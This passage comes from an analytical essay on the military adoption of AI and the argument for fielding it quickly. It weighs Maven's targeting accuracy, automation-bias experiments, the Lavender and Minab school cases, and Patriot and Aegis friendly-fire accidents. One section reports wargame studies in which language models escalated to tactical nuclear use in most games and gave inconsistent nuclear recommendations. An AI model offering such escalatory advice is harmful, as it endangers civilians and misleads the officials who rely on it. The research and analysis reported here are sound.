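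An enemy who learns what the software gets wrong can cause errors on purpose. Steckler mentions a case in which US Marines fooled an AI surveillance system. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Wide adoption makes such tricks more valuable because every unit that runs the same software has the same blind spots, while those of human analysts vary. A force that updates its software quickly could also fix a flaw quickly if it notices the problem.

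Unwanted escalation is rarer but could do far more harm. A warning system that misclassifies a military exercise as an attack might start a war that neither side wanted. Horowitz lists possible causes of escalation, including machine miscalculation, accidents, and combat that moves too fast for people to step in and stop it. He thinks the danger depends mostly on whether nuclear-armed states expect their weapons to survive a first strike. A government that fears losing its weapons within minutes has more reason to let machines respond.

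Finally, people may trust a system too much and accept its output even when other evidence should raise doubt, a tendency called automation bias. This makes every other kind of error more likely to go unnoticed, because human review catches errors only when the reviewer disagrees with the machine.

### Maven's accuracy and the price of an error

In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that these were the most recent public figures, and no newer ones appear to have come out since.

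Accuracy also varies widely with the task and the conditions. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. A week into its first combat trials, an early version with a narrower job could recognize people, vehicles and types of building in drone video about 80% of the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran, where the true rate could have been higher or lower.

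A machine that is less accurate than analysts can still be the better choice if it is much faster. Suppose analysts process 100 items a day and the machine processes 1,000. At the 2024 rates, the analysts get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the machine gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The machine adds 516 correct results and 384 errors, so it is worse than the analysts only if an error does more than about 1.34 times as much harm as a correct result does good (516 ÷ 384).

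Whether errors do that much harm depends on how the label is used. If a wrong label only sends a drone to take a second look, it wastes a few minutes of flying, probably a much smaller loss than the gain from finding a real launcher. But if the label leads straight to a strike, the error wastes a missile and perhaps kills civilians or friendly troops, a loss that is easily more than 1.34 times the value of an ordinary target.

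Human review can completely change the outcome. In the table below, careful reviewers are as accurate as the analysts were in 2024, so they approve 84% of the machine's correct results and 16% of its wrong ones. Rushed reviewers approve all of the correct results and 90% of the wrong ones.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Worse than analysts alone if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 84 | 16 | – |
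| Machine alone | 600 | 400 | 1.34 times a correct result |
| Machine alone at 30% accuracy | 300 | 700 | 0.32 times |
| Machine with rushed review | 600 | 360 | 1.5 times |
| Machine with careful review | 504 | 64 | 8.75 times |

The row for 30% accuracy makes the machine look slightly worse than it should by comparison, since analysts would presumably do worse in bad weather too. The row for careful review may overstate the results, because it assumes that people who used to process 100 items a day can check 1,000. Checking a detection is quicker than searching a whole image, but perhaps not ten times quicker. The row also assumes that the reviewers and the machine make unrelated mistakes, although a good camouflage net may fool both.

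Identifying more targets is worth less when a force can't attack them all. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. If they had picked 340 of the machine's results without review, about 204 would have been right and 136 wrong, and the machine would have been worse than the analysts if an error did more harm than a correct result did good. With careful review, about 302 would have been right. A force that can identify more targets than it can strike loses little by using its spare processing speed to check results.

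### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

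In most rounds the person then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Learning about AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice until they know enough to be wary of it. People were also slightly more likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, so a military that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could make overreliance worse.

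But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment, because they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

The follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets, who are likely to command troops, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

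These results are encouraging for the speed argument because they suggest that training can reduce automation bias without slowing adoption. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar, so training may not explain the whole difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

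Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust, but that figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

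The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm. It also gave people a one-word identification, whereas a language model can give reasons. Kane and Chaudhry worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators too deferential. Research outside the military supports part of this concern. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that explanations can increase overreliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

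Making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance, according to the same review. Maven's yellow boxes instead show analysts where to look before they have searched the image themselves. Searching every image first would remove most of the time saved, but analysts could do it for a random sample, or for targets where a mistake would be especially serious.

More accurate software won't necessarily make reviewers better at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If Maven reached 95% accuracy, it would make far fewer errors, but its users might catch a smaller share of those that remained.

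Using a language model as the reviewer might not solve this either, since it could also rely too heavily on its tools. *Trusting the Tool* tests for that problem in models that use another program to look for security flaws in code. A model that summarizes Maven's detections similarly depends on another system's output.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study whether language models would give dangerous advice in a crisis. In the first well-known study, from 2024, five models played countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models in that study were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

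*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

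Claude used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and a model deliberately chose it only once. No model picked any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

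The models look much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI. The study used single multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Eight models answered each version of 151 scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but every model chose to use them in less than 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

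The length of the games explains only part of this gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the gap may come from facing an opponent that also escalates, trying to win a game, or differences between the models.

The inconsistency of the answers may matter more to a staff officer than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might have produced a nuclear threat.

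Neither study shows that AI would cause a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses to compare with the models' answers, and experts might disagree as much as the models did. Their questions also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the more likely danger is that a tired official accepts bad advice from a model. The studies are a good reason for a headquarters to test a model's advice several times, in a realistic sequence of decisions, before relying on it.

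### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious claims about rushed human review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry summarize an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza. Officers put its error rate at 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to kill each person. If those figures are right, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, and at that pace one person could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours.

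The Israeli military disputes parts of this reporting. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post article, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They also think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification its commanders required before a strike.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If reviewers had 20 seconds, they needed more time and perhaps better training. If commanders had knowingly accepted a high risk of error, training reviewers to doubt the machine would have made little difference, because the reviewers were following the rules. In either case, killing someone wrongly flagged has no military benefit. But officers estimated the 10% figure rather than measuring it, so Lavender is weak evidence of how accurate such systems are.

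### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to the 182 reported by Iranian state media. Many people asked whether an AI system had mistaken the school for a military building. The evidence so far suggests that old data is a more likely cause than a model error.

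The United States had listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, calls the missed note and the disconnected systems the two central failures.

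In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had already cited sources who said people were at fault. Reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

Later reporting gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators in an unreleased Pentagon review had cited flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes of the strike. Erfan (2026) repeats these findings, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role because it was only one of the four causes.

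Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised to provide, and they would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of mistake, an error of omission.

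This could have happened without Maven misidentifying anything, so raising its accuracy from 60% to 99% might not have saved the school. Testers would have been more likely to find the problem by planting outdated records in an exercise and seeing whether the targeting team noticed.

It is less clear that speed caused the mistake. Planners may have had months to check a target for the opening day, and a slower campaign that used the same database could have hit the same building. Still, an article in Lawfare argues that AI produces bad results from bad data at unprecedented speed and scale, which is a reasonable worry about a day with about 1,000 strikes.

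The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which credits Bloomberg. The Pentagon can still share the lessons privately with Maven's other users, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

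## Friendly-fire cases and automation fielded too early

Critics of fast adoption often cite friendly fire, because a weapon that kills its own side weakens the force that uses it. An accident counts against the speed argument only if automation caused the error or contributed heavily to it, more testing or training would probably have prevented it, and the loss was greater than what the force gained by having the system when it did.

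The result of the third test depends on what the system is compared with. A missile defense with a dangerous fault can be much better than no missile defense but much worse than the same system with the fault fixed. The comparison with the fixed system is usually the relevant one, because the dispute over speed is about whether to spend time finding and fixing faults. But that comparison has to include what the enemy would have done while the force waited.

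### The Tornado

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent toward its base. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classifies radar targets partly by how they fly, and the descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

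The battery then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so its crew didn't know. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have stopped the Tornado from sending that code too.

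The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. With a better picture of the surrounding airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the track as friendly.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. They fired, but if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

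The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft, attributing the misidentification to its failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also found that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The two investigations' findings are compatible, because a crew can follow its procedures and still kill an ally if the procedures are bad.

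The Tornado case passes the first test. The Patriot crew launched the missile, but the software had misidentified the Tornado as a weapon flying straight at them. The case probably passes the second test as well, since training on false alarms would have given the crew a reason to hesitate. However, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended one remedy that did not involve Patriot, which was for every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after takeoff.

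### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. A person made the final mistake, so the case only partly passes the first test. But according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them. Better testing of how the radar treated friendly aircraft might have prevented the incident.

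After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the software could pick a target but not fire at it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed about a week after the F-16 incident. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

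Several Patriot radars were operating close together and following the same aircraft. Their pulses interfered, and the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it began searching with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

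This incident most clearly passes the first test. The software reported a target that wasn't there and then fired at it, and the officer whose order caused it to fire either didn't know or had forgotten that it would. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterward than it had at the time.

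The second test is harder to apply. *Machine Failing* concedes that developers would have struggled to discover the false tracks before the war. But a single drill would have shown what happened when launchers in automatic mode went from standby to ready. Commanders had adopted the standby procedure as a safety measure less than two weeks earlier, in the middle of a war, so it was the newest and least tested part of the system.

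### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defense in the war "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace that some 60 Patriot batteries were monitoring.

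Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but two of the 11 targets it engaged in the whole war, or 18%, were friendly. (*Machine Failing* gives 25%, because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong shots. An AI system that looks for rare targets among many harmless objects would have the same problem.

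Such a low rate is also hard to measure in a trial. Testers would need about 61,000 friendly flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shootdown (1 − (1 − 1/20,500)⁶¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). No test range can host that many, but testers can look for the separate failures that lead to a shootdown, which are much more common. For example, an exercise can show how often IFF fails to respond or how often the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile.

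Exercises had shown some of this. The board wrote that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many of them, and said it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Hawley says similar incidents also occurred in operational tests before the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, and by his account a specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own warning, but the board's finding on IFF doesn't depend on his account.

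Testing had already caught some of the faults, but the Army hadn't fixed them. More testing would have helped only if someone could have required the Army to make repairs. The Pentagon's test director still doesn't have that power.

### What Patriot gained and lost

In the 1991 Gulf War, one Iraqi Scud that Patriot failed to intercept hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. If Patriot prevented even one strike a fifth as deadly in 2003, it saved more lives than the three lost to its friendly fire that year.

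Skeptics thought Patriot's achievement was modest. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports the view of Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, that Patriot had faced only ballistic missiles slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and had failed against Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly agreed about the ballistic missiles, but replied that they were still fairly demanding targets, in part because of their short range.

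Fielding the Patriot was probably better than having no Patriot at all, but it was worse than fielding one with narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, the right IFF codes, and crews who had practiced on false alarms. Those changes would not have made it worse at stopping ballistic missiles, so the Army gained almost nothing by going to war without them.

Because of the accidents, the force also lost the use of the system. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask for approval. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", and that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

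### Whether "premature" is the right word

Patriot entered service in January 1984, 19 years before it shot down the Tornado. Kane and Chaudhry, who use the case to warn about AI, describe Patriot as mature and narrow in scope. They argue that language models are neither, so fielding them within 30 days would be riskier. This may be right, but it also makes Patriot a strange example of a system that the military adopted too fast.

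Patriot's automatic mode is a better example of premature automation. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of error because they expected it to be used only in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and a radar track can be ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode.

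That changed in 1991, when Scuds arrived too quickly for crews to handle each step of an engagement themselves. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war with great confidence in automatic mode. It then reduced operator training and used less experienced crews. By 2003, the system was old, and its software and crews were poorly prepared for the job it was doing.

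Long use is therefore not a good enough reason to trust a system. A language model might summarize reports for a year without a serious error and still be untested at ranking targets. To learn from Patriot, the Pentagon should require new tests when a system's job or software changes.

*Machine Failing* blames a different part of the process, and its argument partly favors the advocates of speed. Patriot came out of a waterfall process, in which the buyer fixes the requirements before the developer designs, builds and tests the system. Soldiers try the product only at the end, when changing it is expensive. One early Patriot interface was so sensitive that Hawley said an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface because it had already paid for it.

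Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a similar complaint to Congress about programs that keep users away from the people building their tools. Shorter cycles with soldiers involved from the start might well have produced a safer Patriot. That supports testing earlier and more often, but it doesn't support Hegseth's cuts to independent testing.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The victims were civilians, so this was not friendly fire, but the case often comes up in the same debate because the ship had Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks and classifies aircraft and matches weapons to them.

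Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter would. The captain had about four minutes after it first appeared on radar to decide whether to fire. The official investigation found the sensor data accurate, and official inquiries mainly blamed human error. On that account, the case fails the first test.

*Machine Failing* makes a good case that the system still contributed. The display gave the aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s, he pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator of altitude change.

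Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, then used the old number for a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy plane, which was descending. This would explain why several people made the same mistake, but another possible explanation is that the crew misread the airliner's distance, which was falling, as its altitude.

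More realistic testing might have exposed the problem with the display. Three weeks after the shootdown, Congress's auditors reported that Aegis crews could work out roughly where, when and how a mock attack would come. Crews who could predict the attack would have little need to check whether an unknown aircraft was climbing. The auditors had finished their interviews before the accident, so hindsight cannot have influenced what people told them.

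On the third test, Aegis was valuable to the Navy, but the relevant alternative was Aegis with an altitude indicator. Adding one would presumably have cost very little, and the 290 deaths clearly outweigh that cost. The case is therefore good evidence for testing a system together with its crew, but weak evidence that machines make bad decisions.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had mistaken the jet for a missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Both of the jet's crew members ejected safely. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, faulted the captain's decision to fire. It also found problems with the ship's identification systems and too little training with the rest of the carrier group.

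This resembles the Tornado accident, in which the equipment failed to identify a friendly aircraft and the people did not correct the mistake. The case partly passes the first test and fully passes the second, because training together was an available remedy. It probably fails the third, since the Navy lost a jet but no lives, and Aegis was helping to defend its ships against frequent missile and drone attacks. Aegis had also been at sea for about four decades, so nobody had rushed it into service.

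### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the Iran campaign. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses," which could mean a ground-based missile battery or a fighter, and said the cause was under investigation.

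Many people assumed it meant a battery. On March 5, New Lines Magazine linked the incident to the dangers of AI and to Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic. The article said the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot missile, although it also mentioned that the Wall Street Journal had already reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. It acknowledged that the cause might never become public.

Later evidence pointed to the fighter. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarizes reports that a single Kuwaiti pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that damage to one of the American jets was consistent with an air-to-air missile. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and CENTCOM did not confirm them.

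The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final finding by early December. Valduga (2026) wrote in late September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets simply as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait.

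On the current evidence, the Kuwait case fails the first test because a person most likely fired at the wrong aircraft. Automation could still have played a part. A ground radar system might have identified the jets to the pilot as hostile, or an IFF query might have failed, as happened in 2003. Without the final report, nobody outside the investigation can say whether testing or training would have helped, so the second test can't be applied yet. The loss was large. By late September, friendly fire had destroyed three F-15Es in the campaign, while Iran had destroyed one.

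On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This case calls for the same caution, because the finding could describe a pilot's mistake, a software error or both.

### The case for fielding early anyway

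People also cause friendly fire without automation. If the reports from Kuwait are right, one pilot destroyed more friendly aircraft in a few minutes than Patriot did in the whole 2003 invasion. Some automation prevents these mistakes. IFF is automatic, and the British inquiry concluded that a working IFF system would have saved the Tornado.

A fair comparison would measure how often people and machines misidentify aircraft in the same conditions. Testers could replay recorded radar tracks to crews with and without the software and count the mistakes. Accidents alone can't show these error rates, because they leave out the occasions when a person or a machine correctly held fire.

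Delay also causes deaths, as the strike on the barracks at Dhahran shows. Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists had already written a correction but did not make it a priority, because they doubted that soldiers would leave the system running for so long. The strike killed 28 people, more than nine times as many as Patriot's friendly fire killed in 2003.

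This case is the best support here for the speed argument, since delivering one software update sooner might have saved those soldiers. It is also an example of poor testing, because a trial in which soldiers ran the system for as long as they did in the war would have shown how urgent the correction was.

Hawley criticizes Patriot but does not want to abandon its automatic mode. He writes that a crew can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. If the Army had waited for a perfect automatic mode, it would have had no good defense against such an attack.

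Some equipment fielded urgently has worked well. The usual American example is the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq from 2007, when roadside bombs were killing soldiers in lighter vehicles. But a truck is easier to field safely in a hurry than targeting software, because it doesn't select targets and engineers can test it by setting off a bomb under it before any soldier rides in it.

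Ukraine's $300 guidance modules are a closer comparison. If a module raises a drone's chance of reaching its target from 15% to 75%, the middle of the ranges CSIS found, it lowers the cost per drone that gets through whenever the drone itself costs more than $75 (d ÷ 0.15 > (d + 300) ÷ 0.75, where d is the drone's price in dollars). Waiting a year for a better module would have wasted a great many drones, and when a module fails, usually only the drone carrying it is lost.

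The same kind of speed can make software safer. *Machine Failing* contrasts its three accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the US Air Force used software from a program called Kessel Run. Its developers had worked in short cycles with feedback from users throughout, and the study credits this approach with reducing the risk of accidents. This suggests that the Army could have corrected Patriot's faults sooner if operators had been able to report problems directly to programmers who were obliged to fix them, although Kabul is a single case and planning an airlift is different from choosing targets.

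## Whether assurance makes adoption faster

More testing and training would probably have made Patriot safer, but would also have taken time. Pentagon officials have often claimed that careful assurance saves more time than it takes, and that a military that does it well will therefore adopt AI sooner. If they are right, the third premise of the speed argument is wrong about testing, and officials who cut tests to speed up adoption are delaying it.

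The claim that assurance makes adoption faster has four versions, any of which could be true without the others. Users may adopt a system more readily if they trust it. Testers who start early may find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Clear rules may free cautious officials to approve new tools. Allies may share systems more readily if they can verify them.

### From ethical principles to "drive adoption"

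The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and in May 2021 it set out an approach called Responsible AI for putting them into practice. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 implementation plan says that Responsible AI speeds up adoption by fostering trust, which overcomes "uncertainty and hesitancy."

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, told a forum in October 2024 that the Pentagon had to act "not just rapidly, but also responsibly", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. Her statement is compatible with responsibility slowing adoption somewhat. Johnson, the Pentagon's head of Responsible AI, made a stronger claim in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a set of 2025 slides with the motto "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". Johnson wrote that ensuring the trust of warfighters "catalyzes adoption".

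Two former Pentagon officials made a similar case that August for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) called the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". They accept much of the speed argument, since they think adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. But they say worries about military AI sometimes delay projects because people misunderstand the Pentagon's existing guardrails, such as human oversight.

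Their main example is a program that connects military operations centers around the world. Its users worked directly with engineers, and it had a basic working version in 18 months and was in use globally six months later. The program shows that the Pentagon can validate a system and still field it quickly, but not that validation sped it up, because the involvement of users and senior leaders throughout could also explain the pace. Plumb is also not a neutral judge, since she used to run CDAO, which led the work.

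Plumb and Horowitz also predicted that moving CDAO under the research and engineering branch would slow adoption. In May 2026 a CDAO official, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network that the new structure had given the office an opportunity "to move much more quickly". He had an interest in saying so, but the growth of GenAI.mil fits his account better than their prediction.

Under the Trump administration, CDAO still says on its website that "technology is useless without trust". But Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum redefined Responsible AI to include using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

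A GAO audit published on October 14, 2026, found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 posts, and CDAO officials told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry write that the division began building clearer testing processes in the spring, then lost staff to a buyout program and an order to return to the office.

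GAO begins the audit by saying that the Pentagon must develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it", but the audit does not measure whether responsible development has that effect. Its auditors counted finished tasks and filled posts, and surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, and four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets. To test the claim about speed, GAO would have had to compare how quickly units adopted systems developed with and without responsible AI work, and 10 unrepresentative projects can't provide that comparison.

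### Users take up what they trust

A soldier who doubts a tool may ignore it or keep doing the work by hand, in which case the system counts as fielded but nobody has really adopted it. The warship captain off Yemen who put off an AI update is an example. Kane and Chaudhry treat it as a basic point that operators "adopt AI they trust and refuse what they don't".

Pilots did something similar in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop software for air combat. Expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. An Australian Army Research Centre study of people making choices in realistic simulations also suggests that users may sometimes ignore a decision aid's output.

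*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest relevant experiments, which tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to reject the system's advice, especially when a strike risked a lot of collateral damage. They rejected it less when the system had features that explained its output, though an explanation is not evidence that a system works.

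In the West Point experiment, which dealt more directly with assurance, cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues found almost no such effect among civilians of the same age, so evidence of testing may persuade only people who have learned to look for it. The description was also unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows only that a claim of testing increases reliance.

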